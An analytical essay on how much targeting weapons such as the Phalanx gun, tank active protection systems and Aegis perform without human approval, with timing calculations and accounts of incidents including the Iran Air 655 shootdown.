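# Machine decision-making in offensive and defensive weapons

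## Who decides what between detecting a target and firing

Some weapons can detect, choose and fire at a target without a person approving each shot. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), trace the first automatic air defence, the Mark 56, to American laboratories during the Second World War. Ship guns, missile defences and tank protection systems have since worked on much the same principle, and nearly all of them exist to stop something already flying at the people they protect. With a few exceptions, people have continued to choose the targets of offensive weapons. To judge the reasons governments and armed forces have for this difference, we need to know which decisions the machine makes, which ones a person makes, and when.

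### One missile, step by step

An engagement is the act of firing at, jamming or otherwise attacking one target. The steps in the engagement sequence are detect, track, classify, select, decide, fire and assess.

If a warship's radar detects an anti-ship missile 15 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, the crew has 50 seconds before it reaches the ship.

Machines detect and track targets. The radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes, and a computer links successive echoes to calculate the target's course and speed. A sailor watching the screen may notice something odd about a track, but nobody plots tracks by hand at this pace. The Russian S-400 air defence system can reportedly track more than 300 targets at a time and fire at more than 36 of them.

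The software then classifies the detected object by comparing its track with a target profile, meaning the measurable features, such as speed, heading, heat or radar signal, that make a weapon treat something as a target. For the Phalanx, an American ship gun, Boulanin and Verbruggen list three tests: whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed falls inside a range that the crew can adjust. These tests don't establish that the object is a missile, so a friendly jet heading toward the ship could in principle pass all three.

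Missile defences often add identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system by which an aircraft answers a coded query to show that it is friendly. A correct answer suggests that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because its transponder may be faulty. Most short-range guns lack IFF. People can also consider information that radar cannot measure, such as which airliners are due, where the ship's own helicopters are, and whether anyone currently has a reason to attack. Crews enter some of this information beforehand by loading the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and marking zones where it is safe to fire.

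When several missiles arrive at once, software ranks them. On a short-range gun, it generally puts the most imminent threat first. In a system that defends a whole city, it calculates where each rocket is likely to land and whether it is worth an interceptor. An operator can change the order if there is time.

Most of the argument is about the decision to fire. In one arrangement, the weapon fires only if an operator approves. In the other, it fires as soon as a track satisfies the rules, unless an operator stops it. Either way, the computer aims and times the shot. Britain's Rapier missile system takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching at it. Afterwards the radar shows whether the track has broken up, and a person may want to check that too. If the incoming missile is still approaching, the sequence starts again with fewer seconds left.

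When writers say that a weapon "selects" or "decides", they mean that its software has compared a measurement with a stored rule and that the result has triggered the next step. This process does not require the machine to understand anything.

The missile is also easy to recognize because few other things move like it. Against ground targets, weapons rely on automatic target recognition, software that matches sensor data against a library of stored signatures, such as the shape and height of a tank. The technology dates from the 1970s. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, it works reliably in good weather and against a plain background, but false detections increase when the weather worsens or the scene becomes cluttered. It also cannot determine whether civilians are standing next to the tank, though a person watching a video feed sometimes can.

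### In, on and out of the loop

The usual way to sort weapons is by who picks the specific target. No definition is universally accepted, but Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, note that writers most often cite the US Defense Department's 2023 wording. The department distinguishes three levels, which roughly match three popular phrases about a decision "loop".

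| Level | Phrase | Who picks the specific target | What a person can do once the weapon is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Human in the loop | A person | Approve each shot; with some missiles, nothing after launch |
| Operator-supervised weapon | Human on the loop | The machine, under rules that people set | Watch, and stop it |
| Autonomous weapon without supervision | Human out of the loop | The machine, under rules that people set | Nothing in time to affect the attack |

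The United States defines an autonomous weapon as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The definition therefore includes operator-supervised weapons, even though a person sits at the console.

A semi-autonomous weapon can still be highly automatic. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give the example of the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres, switched on two underwater microphones and steered for the noise of a ship's propeller. The submarine's crew had already found a ship and aimed at it, so a person was in the loop. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range also makes the choice, but cannot see the target and has only the radar data, altitude, speed and IFF signals that a computer passes on.

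Some critics object that a homing missile has a seeker and so selects its target too. Scharre and Horowitz reply that autonomous weapons would then have existed for some seventy years and the debate would be needless, which is more an argument from convenience than a refutation. Their argument from physics is better. A homing missile's seeker covers a narrow area for a short time, so it is useless unless somebody has pointed it at a particular target. A loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area and then dives onto a target, can search widely, and its users need not know what is down there when they launch it.

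That distinction holds as long as the target stays roughly where the person thought it was. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives a hypothetical case where it can fail. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones hunt for them one at a time, it is hard to say whether a person selected those targets or only the original formation.

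Writers also use the loop phrases differently. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) uses "on the loop" as another name for semi-autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz class the Phalanx gun as human-supervised, but the entry counts it as out of the loop because no human can monitor and react at the gun's speed. The entry's reasoning has some force, because the difference between on and out of the loop is one of degree. A commander who can switch off a sentry gun has some control over it, but how much depends on whether anyone is watching and how many shots the gun fires before somebody reaches the switch.

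### One weapon, several modes

Many weapons can work at more than one of these levels. Air defences commonly have one mode in which the operator must approve each launch and another in which the operator can only abort, and crews choose between them according to the threat. On American warships with the Aegis combat system, the fully automatic mode is for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. The South Korean maker of the Super aEgis II sentry gun first designed it to carry out every step alone. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes, so the company reworked the gun to offer three modes. The company told a reporter that all its customers had chosen the mode in which a person must unlock the gun and give the command to shoot.

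The same goes for some newer attack weapons. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said an operator makes the final decision to attack or abort. Used that way, the Altius is a semi-autonomous weapon.

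Whether a weapon is autonomous therefore depends on the mode its crew has set, and calling it an "autonomous weapon" without naming that mode leaves out important information. An outsider who has only the wreckage or the sales brochure may be unable to find out which mode was used.

### Rules, activation and the single shot

People make three separate decisions about a weapon that can fire by itself. First, they set its rules, often long before any target appears. These rules specify which target profiles and speeds qualify, which targets take priority, and which zones are off limits. Second, they activate the weapon in a certain place and for a certain time. Third, they may approve or stop an individual shot.

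Weapons described as having removed the human have nearly always removed only the human decision about each shot. People still write the rules and switch the weapon on. In a 2013 report excerpted by Scharre and Horowitz, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called this the "wider loop", in which humans programme the goals, activate the weapon and, if necessary, deactivate it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had gone further in 2012, declaring that humans supervise all systems to some degree, so no fully autonomous weapons exist.

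Setting up a weapon in advance is not always the same as choosing its target. The people who set a landmine's trigger weight and bury it do not decide which particular lorry will drive over it. How much these earlier decisions settle depends on how tightly they limit the weapon. A captain who switches a gun to automatic for ten minutes, over empty sea and for a narrow range of target speeds, has come close to choosing the target. People who send a munition to search a wide area for hours for anything that emits a certain radar signal have decided much less about what it will hit, although they also fix the area, time and category of target in advance.

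The power to stop a shot can also be limited in practice. Heyns warned that a machine may work too fast for its supervisor, who may also be unable to see what it is acting on, and that such a supervisor is effectively out of the loop. Scharre and Horowitz concede that operators may have too little time to prevent a wrong engagement, but write that they can keep the weapon from going on to others. That power is still worth having, especially because the crew of a ship or tank sits next to the weapon and can physically disable it if the software fails or an enemy hacks it.

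Hepworth and colleagues describe the human role as moving from control to command, from directing each action to setting the purpose and the limits. They welcome the move and regard the popular demand for "meaningful human control" as too close to micromanagement. (Diplomats at the UN talks now speak of "context-appropriate human judgement and control".) The comparison with military command is weak in one respect, because an officer who gives a subordinate a purpose and limits counts on that person to notice when the order no longer fits the situation. Target recognition of the kind that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed cannot do that, since it detects only what matches a stored signature.

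### Defence and attack

"Defensive" and "offensive" describe what a weapon is used for. In defensive use, it stops an incoming weapon, such as a missile closing on a ship or a rocket falling towards a town. In offensive use, it searches for a target that may be idle, such as a parked tank. The distinction can blur, since a system such as Aegis can carry out both kinds of mission.

Armed forces rely on the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, whatever its legal standing. The usual justification for letting a machine fire in defence is lack of time. A person cannot decide on each shot when incoming weapons arrive too fast, as in a time-critical attack, or when there are too many to deal with one by one, as in a saturation attack. Attackers face these conditions less often because they choose when and where to strike.

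Scharre and Horowitz add that supervised defences have fired only at objects, or materiel targets, and have never been meant for use against people. But the objects they list are missiles, rockets and aircraft, and many aircraft have people in them.

### How common such weapons are

In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defences that can select and attack targets under human supervision. The list includes the United States, Russia and China, but also Chile, Norway and Kuwait. The number of countries with such a system in service was probably somewhat lower.

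In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen gave a much larger figure of at least 89 countries with "automatic" air defences. Their map of those countries also includes "semi-automatic" systems, and the two counts measure different things, so the higher figure does not mean that the practice tripled in two years.

Boulanin and Verbruggen's SIPRI dataset held 381 types of military system, armed and unarmed, in service or under development. Of these, 154 could carry out at least some of the targeting steps. In 50 of the 154, the machine only gave advice and a person decided whether to attack. Another 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement. For 31 more, they could not establish whether the weapon could attack on its own. The remaining 24 were surveillance systems, all but one of them known to be unarmed. The survey was not exhaustive, and it left out guided missiles and bombs.

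Most of the 49 systems defended ships, vehicles or bases against incoming projectiles. Loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons that Boulanin and Verbruggen knew could find and attack targets on their own. Both findings are about a decade old and predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the attack drones that came out of that war.

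## Ship guns and tank protection systems that fire in seconds

Whether defenders have time to approve each shot can be calculated from how far away they first detect an incoming weapon and how fast it flies. The best-documented case is the Phalanx, a gun mounted on US Navy warships as a last defence against missiles.

### The Phalanx in automatic mode

In October 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-designed Styx missiles. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, fleets had until then prepared for attacks by piloted aircraft, and their warships had no defence against a small, fast, low-flying missile. The US Navy tried both missiles and guns as defences. General Dynamics made the gun by automating an Army anti-aircraft cannon, and had a prototype at sea by 1973. The first production guns went aboard the carrier Coral Sea in 1980.

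The Phalanx is a 20-millimetre cannon with six rotating barrels, on a single mount with its two radars. The current version fires 75 rounds a second, so a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 20 seconds.

In automatic mode, an engagement starts when the search radar, which turns 90 times a minute, picks up an incoming object about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) away. The computer starts a track and applies the gun's three tests, which cover closing distance, path and speed. Accounts of the path test differ. Boulanin and Verbruggen, who cite NavWeaps, describe it as whether the object's predicted path ends at the ship. NavWeaps itself describes it as whether the object could manoeuvre to hit the ship, given its heading and speed. Many more aircraft would meet this looser test, including some that are only flying by.

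At about 5 miles the second radar, which directs the gun, locks onto the object. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles, well beyond the 1,490 metres that NavWeaps lists as the standard round's effective range, but the bullets need time to reach the target. They leave the barrel at 1,113 metres a second. Even if they never slowed down, the first ones fired at a missile 3.7 kilometres away and closing at 300 metres a second would take 2.6 seconds to hit it, and the gun would have fired nearly 200 more rounds by then.

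The gun corrects its own aim as it fires. Its tracking radar follows both the missile and the outgoing bullets, and the computer moves the barrels to close the gap between them. According to NavWeaps, the third round is usually on target. If that is right, the accuracy comes from the initial aim rather than these corrections, because the first round has travelled only about 30 metres when the third leaves the barrel.

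The bullets contain no explosive. They either set off the missile's warhead or punch holes in its body, so that the rush of air tears it apart. The software counts a kill when the track vanishes from the radar, or when the object abruptly changes speed and direction as it breaks up. The gun then stops firing or turns to the next threat. It can process up to six threats at a time.

The crew does most of its work before the engagement. Sailors load the magazine, adjust the speed limits if they want to, and switch the gun to automatic. During the engagement, an operator can watch from a panel in the ship's combat information centre and override the gun to break off an attack. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy training text, also describes a manual mode, in which the software does everything up to identifying the threat, then displays "recommend fire" and waits for the operator to shoot.

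Whether the Phalanx may fire at a target automatically depends largely on the target's speed. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the gun carries out the whole sequence automatically against anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft. An older Navy fact sheet describes a "man-in-the-loop" system for small boats and helicopters, which newer versions of the gun can also attack. This division fits the time argument, since a boat doing 40 knots needs three minutes to cover the last 3.7 kilometres, which gives an operator time to look at it through a camera.

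Other navies use similar guns. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) compiles public information on 28 air defence systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian AK-630M. The Goalkeeper reportedly responds in five to six seconds and tracks up to 30 targets. Its maker, Thales, advertises that the gun performs every step from surveillance to destruction and then picks the next target, which seems to conflict with the US Navy's claim that only the Phalanx does all this by itself. One source in the catalogue describes the AK-630M as needing no human supervision, while another mentions an operator supervising it from a command centre. Watts and Bode warn that public descriptions of these systems are often vague or contradictory, and that the rules crews follow when using them are largely unknown.

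### How many seconds there are

A ship's radar cannot see a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. The distance in kilometres is roughly

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height),

with both heights in metres. The factor of 4.12 comes from the size of the Earth and the slight bending of radio waves around it. For a radar 16 metres above the water and a missile flying at 4 metres, the sum is 4.12 × (4 + 2), or about 25 kilometres. Mounting the radar higher helps only a little, because of the square root. At 25 metres it would see the same missile at about 29 kilometres, which buys 14 seconds against a missile flying at 300 metres a second and fewer than 5 against one flying at 900.

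Those two speeds represent a missile flying just below the speed of sound and one flying at more than twice the speed of sound. The table shows each missile's approach from the horizon, using NavWeaps' distances for the Phalanx and a rounded effective range of 1.5 kilometres. The last line comes from the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), which rates the gun's effectiveness as low inside half a kilometre.

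| Point in the missile's approach | Distance from ship | Time to impact at 300 m/s | Time to impact at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes over the radar horizon | 25 km | 82 s | 27 s |
| Phalanx search radar picks it up | 18.5 km | 62 s | 21 s |
| Second radar locks on | 9.3 km | 31 s | 10 s |
| Gun opens fire | 3.7 km | 12 s | 4 s |
| Enters effective range | 1.5 km | 5 s | 1.7 s |
| Too close for the gun to do much | 0.5 km | 1.7 s | 0.6 s |

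Most of the gun's effective fire therefore occurs within a band one kilometre deep, which the slower missile crosses in 3.3 seconds and the faster one in 1.1.

A person waiting for a light to come on takes about a quarter of a second to press a button. Approving a shot takes longer, because the operator has to notice the alert, read the track, consider whether the object might be harmless, and then act. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US Fifth Fleet during the Houthi attacks on shipping in the Red Sea, told CBS that a ballistic missile took about 75 seconds from launch to impact, and that a destroyer's captain had "about 9 to 15 seconds" of that to decide whether to shoot it down, according to the Palestine Chronicle. Those decisions concerned longer-range interceptors, and the missiles came from high up instead of skimming the sea, but the figure is still a rough measure of how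 quickly a trained crew can make this kind of choice.

By the times in the table, if a person took 9 to 15 seconds to approve the shot once the missile was within the gun's effective range, either missile would hit the ship before the decision was made. The person could approve the shot earlier, since the Phalanx detects the slower missile 49 seconds before it opens fire and the faster one 16 seconds before. But 16 seconds is about Cooper's upper limit and leaves no margin for late detection or confusion. If the operator waits until the second radar has locked on, 19 seconds remain for the slower missile and 6 for the faster.

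The arithmetic rules out human approval in fewer cases than people usually claim. Nobody can approve a shot at a very fast missile, or at any missile that the crew notices late, and still leave the gun enough time to work. Someone can approve a shot at a single slow missile that the radar detects at the horizon, and the existence of a manual mode suggests that the Navy agrees. Several missiles at once would leave less time for each. Kunstmann (2025) puts the official position more broadly in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for one of the Navy's weapons centres, writing that the Navy's close-in weapons were created for automated responses "that exceed human reaction times". This is certainly true of correcting the aim between bursts, which no person could do at any missile speed.

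An operator who approves a shot in a few seconds may not add much, because he or she sees the same radar track that the software has already tested. People can contribute knowledge that doesn't come from the radar, but they can apply most of it in advance, when they choose the gun's mode.

The calculation also assumes that the object is a missile. It shows that only a machine can fire in time against a fast missile, but not that the software has classified the object correctly. Nor does it establish whether the gun should be in automatic mode on a particular day, since that depends on how likely an attack is and on what else is flying or sailing nearby. An airliner near a coastal airport is also fast, low and sometimes heading towards a ship. In a video described in The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737*, a Phalanx points its barrels at a Boeing 737 passing overhead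 while the sailors beside it laugh and tell it "no", and then lowers them again. The gun did not fire, but its software had evidently selected the airliner as an object to track.

### What happened aboard five ships

In 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby instead of in automatic mode. NavWeaps concludes that the gun "failed because it was not turned ON", but this does not establish that it would have stopped both missiles. Standby was the wrong choice in hindsight, but the captain did not know that an attack was coming. The United States was not at war with Iraq, and the Gulf was full of civilian traffic, so a captain had reason to be wary of a gun that could fire by itself.

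Four years later a gun in automatic mode hit a friendly ship. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at a group of warships that included the American battleship Missouri, the frigate Jarrett and the British destroyer Gloucester. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to lure missiles away. According to NavWeaps, the Jarrett's Phalanx was in "automatic target acquisition mode", targeted the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds struck the Missouri, about 5 kilometres away, but injured no one. A missile from the Gloucester destroyed the Silkworm.

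The machine made the error, since it treated a friendly decoy as a target without a person selecting it. NavWeaps calls this a malfunction but does not explain what went wrong. A drifting cloud of chaff should fail a test for missile-like speed, so either the software did not apply the test properly or the cloud briefly produced a track that passed it. Watts and Bode also report that the gun was in automatic mode and malfunctioned, but their footnote leads back to NavWeaps, so their report is not independent confirmation. People also contributed to the accident, because somebody had put the gun in automatic mode with a friendly battleship within reach of its bullets, which can fly 5.5 kilometres, more than three times their effective range. The approaching Silkworm missile created real time pressure, which justified firing quickly at the missile but not at the chaff.

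On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri accidentally shot down an American A-6 Intruder jet during an exercise with the US Navy. The jet was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx gun, but the ship's radar locked onto the jet instead. Both crew members ejected safely. According to NavWeaps, a review board found that the Phalanx was in manual control and that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire while the jet was still in the area the gun could reach.

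Responsibility is easier to assign in this case. The radar followed the wrong object, but radars were known to do this in target practice. The NavWeaps page includes a recollection of a 1967 exercise aboard the destroyer Halsey Powell, in which a fire-control radar locked onto the tow cable and began creeping along it towards the aircraft. A shell cut the cable about halfway along, and the crew of the towing plane called off the exercise at once. Part of the Yūgiri officer's job was to prevent such mistakes, and with no incoming missile, the officer could safely have waited a little longer. The accident therefore suggests that a human order to fire does not guarantee a check on what the machine is aiming at. To judge whether manual mode is more or less dangerous than automatic mode overall, one would need to know how often crews use each.

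The most recent well-documented combat use was on 30 January 2024, when the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile in the Red Sea with its Phalanx gun. A senior defence official confirmed to Military Times that the Phalanx shot down the missile, which had come within a nautical mile of the ship (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). A missile flying at 300 metres a second would cover that distance in about six seconds, although this missile's actual speed is not public. Lendon's CNN report, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, says this was the first use of the gun in that conflict. Officials told CNN that American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more (repeated in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*).

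Nobody has publicly explained why the ship's longer-range weapons did not stop this missile, and the official declined to say. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested to Military Times that the missile may have flown so low that the ship did not detect it until it was well inside the range of the main interceptors. He also noted that the ship might have fired other weapons and missed. Either explanation would fit the gun's purpose, which is to stop whatever gets past the other weapons. The Gravely's gun worked, and the missile came close enough that a hesitant operator could have lost the ship. But the Navy has not disclosed whether the Phalanx was in automatic mode or an operator pressed the button, so the case is not evidence that a machine made the decision or that a person could not have made it.

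For 2025, Kunstmann's article describes live-fire testing, software integration and the gun's possible use as a laser mount. It reports no new engagement, so the Gravely remains the case to rely on.

### Protection systems on tanks

A tank crew has even less time to react than a ship's crew. An active protection system detects a rocket or missile on its way to an armoured vehicle and tries to stop it before it hits. Israel's Trophy and Iron Fist and Russia's Arena are examples. Some systems jam the missile's guidance. Others shoot back, usually with small rockets or something like a shotgun blast, to break up the incoming weapon, set it off early, or knock it to an angle where it is less likely to get through the armour.

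A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at 300 metres a second arrives in a third of a second. A crew member watching a warning light with a finger on the button would take about three-quarters of that time to react. By then the grenade would be about 25 metres away, and the countermeasure would still have to launch and intercept it. The crew would have no time to veto the shot or to think before approving it.

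Boulanin and Verbruggen found 17 tank protection systems that physically attack the incoming projectile. Seven were in use in 2017, and all 17 were designed to go from detection to firing without human action. They call reaction time the key measure of such a system and cite two figures from a report for the US Congress. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can cope with a launch from within 10 metres of the vehicle. These distances must allow for more than the reaction itself, since a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers only 90 metres in 300 milliseconds. Germany's Active Defense System, made by Rheinmetall, reportedly reacts in less than a millisecond.

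Lack of time is a weaker reason to automate the defence against a guided missile fired from far away. At the same speed, a missile fired from three kilometres away would take ten seconds to arrive. The crew could use those seconds only if the vehicle's sensors detected the launch and somebody was free to look. A tank commander cannot count on either, and the same system also has to stop a grenade fired from across the street.

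Before it fires, a tank protection system checks much the same things as a ship gun does. Radar, infrared or ultraviolet sensors detect the projectile, and a computer works out its speed and path. If there are several projectiles, the system ranks them by criteria that manufacturers keep secret, though Boulanin and Verbruggen think these are likely to include time to impact and type of projectile. The Trophy also calculates where the shot came from, which can help the crew fire back. Few harmless objects fly at a tank as fast as a rocket, so false alarms are probably less of a problem than they are for a gun on a ship surrounded by aircraft. Some systems do not cover every direction. The Soviet Drozd, the first to enter service, covered only the 60 degrees in front of the turret, so the crew had to turn the turret towards the expected threat.

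The larger danger is to people standing nearby. Soldiers on foot often move beside tanks, and in a town there may be residents in the street. Many of these systems use explosive rounds, which throw fragments around the vehicle. Speed and path, the two measurements that Boulanin and Verbruggen describe, do not indicate who is within reach of the blast. A system can therefore identify a rocket correctly, destroy it and still kill a soldier beside the tank. Leaving the system off is not safe for people nearby either, because a rocket that hits the tank can also hurt them.

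The US military pioneered these tank protection systems but had not formally fielded one by 2017. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, its concerns included the extremely short reaction time, the risk that an enemy would learn to defeat the system, and the threat to civilians and friendly troops. By then the military was speeding up its purchases in response to the spread of anti-tank missiles. Israel had already used the Trophy on its Merkava tanks in Gaza in 2014 and reported far fewer losses of armoured vehicles than in Lebanon in 2006. The two wars differed in many other ways, so the Trophy may not explain the whole drop. The system reportedly caused no civilian casualties in 2014, which is encouraging, but this record covers only one conflict and leaves out injuries to Israel's own soldiers.

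People aboard the vehicle can override the system or shut it down, but only in time to prevent later shots. The system is therefore "operator-supervised" only over a series of shots, because the human is out of the loop for any single one. US policy still treats such defences of crewed vehicles more leniently than other autonomous weapons.

Published details of the Trophy suggest that its designers still considered it important for an operator to be able to switch it off. A Trophy mounted on an unmanned vehicle shuts down if the vehicle loses contact with its remote operator. Even with a radio link, the operator cannot approve or stop individual shots, but can notice friendly soldiers beside the vehicle and turn the system off before anyone fires a rocket at it.

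## The Aegis ship defence system and the shooting down of Iran Air 655

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, lets a ship's crew write their own tests, whereas the Phalanx applies the same three tests to every track. Aegis missiles also reach much further than the Phalanx's gun. Navy engineers designed the system in the late 1960s to defend ships against aircraft, missiles, other ships and submarines. Its main radar can search for targets, track more than 100 of them and guide missiles at the same time.

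### Rules written in advance

The crew's rules are called doctrine statements. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, describes them as "if-then" statements that operators type in at a console. The "if" part can test a track's position (distance, bearing and height), its movement (course, speed, whether it is approaching, and how close it will pass), whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater, its identity, and its response to the IFF query. For a track that meets these conditions, the "then" part determines whether the system alerts an operator, prepares a shot and waits for approval, or fires unless somebody stops it.

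Before a deployment, the crew finds out the characteristics of the weapons it is likely to face and writes rules to match. The crew should revise these rules when the ship moves to another region, because a rule that is safe in mid-ocean may be dangerous near an airport.

If a captain expects cruise missiles from a coast to the north-east, an officer might write this rule: if an object is in the air to the north-east, within 15 nautical miles, below 500 feet, faster than 450 knots, heading for the ship and not giving a friendly IFF response, fire at it unless an operator intervenes. The numbers are invented, but Montgomery lists tests of this kind. The table applies the tests to a missile and an airliner.

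| Test | Missile skimming the sea | Airliner climbing from an airport |
|---|---|---|
| In the air, to the north-east | Pass | Pass |
| Within 15 nautical miles | 12 miles: pass | 12 miles: pass |
| Below 500 feet | 30 feet: pass | 12,000 feet: fail |
| Faster than 450 knots | 580 knots: pass | 380 knots: fail |
| Heading for the ship | Pass | Pass |
| No friendly IFF answer | Pass | Pass |
| Result | Aegis fires unless stopped | This rule does not apply |

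The missile would arrive in about 75 seconds, and an operator would have far less time than that to stop the launch. The rule excludes the airliner only because the officer included limits on height and speed.

The human judgement here comes before the engagement and covers a class of targets. The captain has decided, possibly before the missile was launched, that anything low, fast and inbound from that direction is worth shooting at while the rule is active. As with the Phalanx, that class could include a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship with a broken transponder.

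A captain can also misjudge how the rules will work together. Operators whom Montgomery interviewed distrusted Aegis partly because they did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact. If a crew cannot predict which tracks its combined rules will apply to, its approval of them means less than the example suggests.

### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic firing

Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings for Aegis. In Manual, the crew does most of the preparation for a shot and orders it. In Semi-Auto, the system works out how to hit the target, and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. Auto-Special is the only setting in which Aegis fires at anything that meets its firing rule unless an operator stops it. A crew can combine settings, for example by using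 Auto-Special against sea-skimming missiles from one direction and Manual against everything else.

The captain is the obvious person to enable Auto-Special. According to Montgomery's interviews, Navy custom is that a human should always decide whether to use lethal force, and that this human should be the commanding officer, although captains delegate some duties to a tactical action officer. The Navy normally runs Aegis with a deliberate break in the automatic sequence before firing. It writes this break into the doctrine statements and backs it up with a physical key, the Fire Inhibit Switch. Turning the key off prevents the ship's vertical launchers from firing missiles, whatever the rules in the computer.

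Montgomery, a Navy commander, thinks this caution could sink a ship. Her paper opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer Nitze in the South China Sea, in which the crew sounds the alarm less than five seconds before missiles flying at three times the speed of sound hit the hull. The time calculation for the Phalanx supports her view for missiles that fast. She recommends trusting the machine more, but her interviewees also gave a reason for distrust that still applies when missiles are fast. Turbulent air and cluttered coastlines can make a radar show contacts that do not exist or miss ones that do, and how often the Aegis radar makes these errors is classified.

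### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The flight left 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable the cruiser's crew had. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes launched two missiles at the airliner. All 290 people on board died.

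Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which could compare the crew's memories with the data Aegis had recorded. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian IFF code. When the captain decided to fire, the aircraft was flying at about 380 knots at about 12,000 feet. Several crew members believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship and speeding up, and one report gave its altitude as 7,800 feet.

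The airliner was misidentified as an F-14 because of a mistake with the IFF equipment. A sailor reported a military code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s, but the recordings contained no such code from the airliner. The investigators' most likely explanation was that he had left the equipment's sampling window on the airport after the airliner flew on, and had picked up a military aircraft there. The report of an F-14 then spread over the ship's internal voice circuits.

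The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the console showed the correct height. The investigators concluded that one of the sailors, already convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, had unconsciously distorted what he read to fit that belief, which they called "scenario fulfillment". An officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain acknowledged him. The ship also radioed seven warnings on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive and three on the civilian distress frequency, but nobody answered.

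Captain Will Rogers made the decision to fire. He had told his superiors that he would engage the aircraft if it came within 20 nautical miles, and they had agreed, provided he warned it first. He then let it come to roughly half that distance, which took about a minute and a half at its recorded speed, before he turned the key that released the missiles.

### How far the machine was to blame

The false identification began with a sailor's reading of the IFF equipment. Other people passed it on, added a descent that was not happening and acted on the result. Fogarty's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed. Some writers still blame the computer for the identification. In *Wired for War* (2009), the political scientist P. W. Singer writes that Aegis displayed an icon that made the airliner look like an F-14, and that the crew trusted the computer over the hard data, but the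 hard data came from Aegis. No software rule selected the airliner and fired at it, so it is wrong to call the case an autonomous misidentification.

Keeping a person in the decision therefore did not prevent the error, but it does not follow that Aegis would have done better alone. The airliner in the table has the height and speed recorded for Flight 655, and the rule there would not have engaged it, but that rule was meant for sea-skimming missiles. A rule meant to stop F-14s would have to cover heights and speeds at which airliners also fly. A rule can also test a track's identity, which the crew can enter, so Aegis could act on a crew's mistaken label.

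The best defence of the crew is that the equipment made the mistake easy. The ship's large screens did not show the aircraft's height. A sailor had to read it as a number on a small display, and could tell whether the aircraft was climbing only by comparing that number with the previous one from memory. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number during the flight and later gave the old number to another aircraft, which was descending. Anybody who looked up the old number could have read that aircraft's falling height instead, though this remains a hypothesis. Even if Aegis worked as designed, the design was poor if it left a tired or frightened person to make that comparison during a gunfight.

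Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that as machines took over more of the work in air defence, operators moved from active control to passive supervision and were left with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". In their view, human control is meaningful only if the operator understands how the system reaches its results and where it tends to fail, knows enough about the situation, and can question what the system proposes. The Vincennes crew could operate the weapon and could have held fire, but they did not know enough about the situation, and their screens made it hard to question the system. The case is a weaker example of crews trusting machines too much, since closer attention to the system's figures would have saved the airliner.

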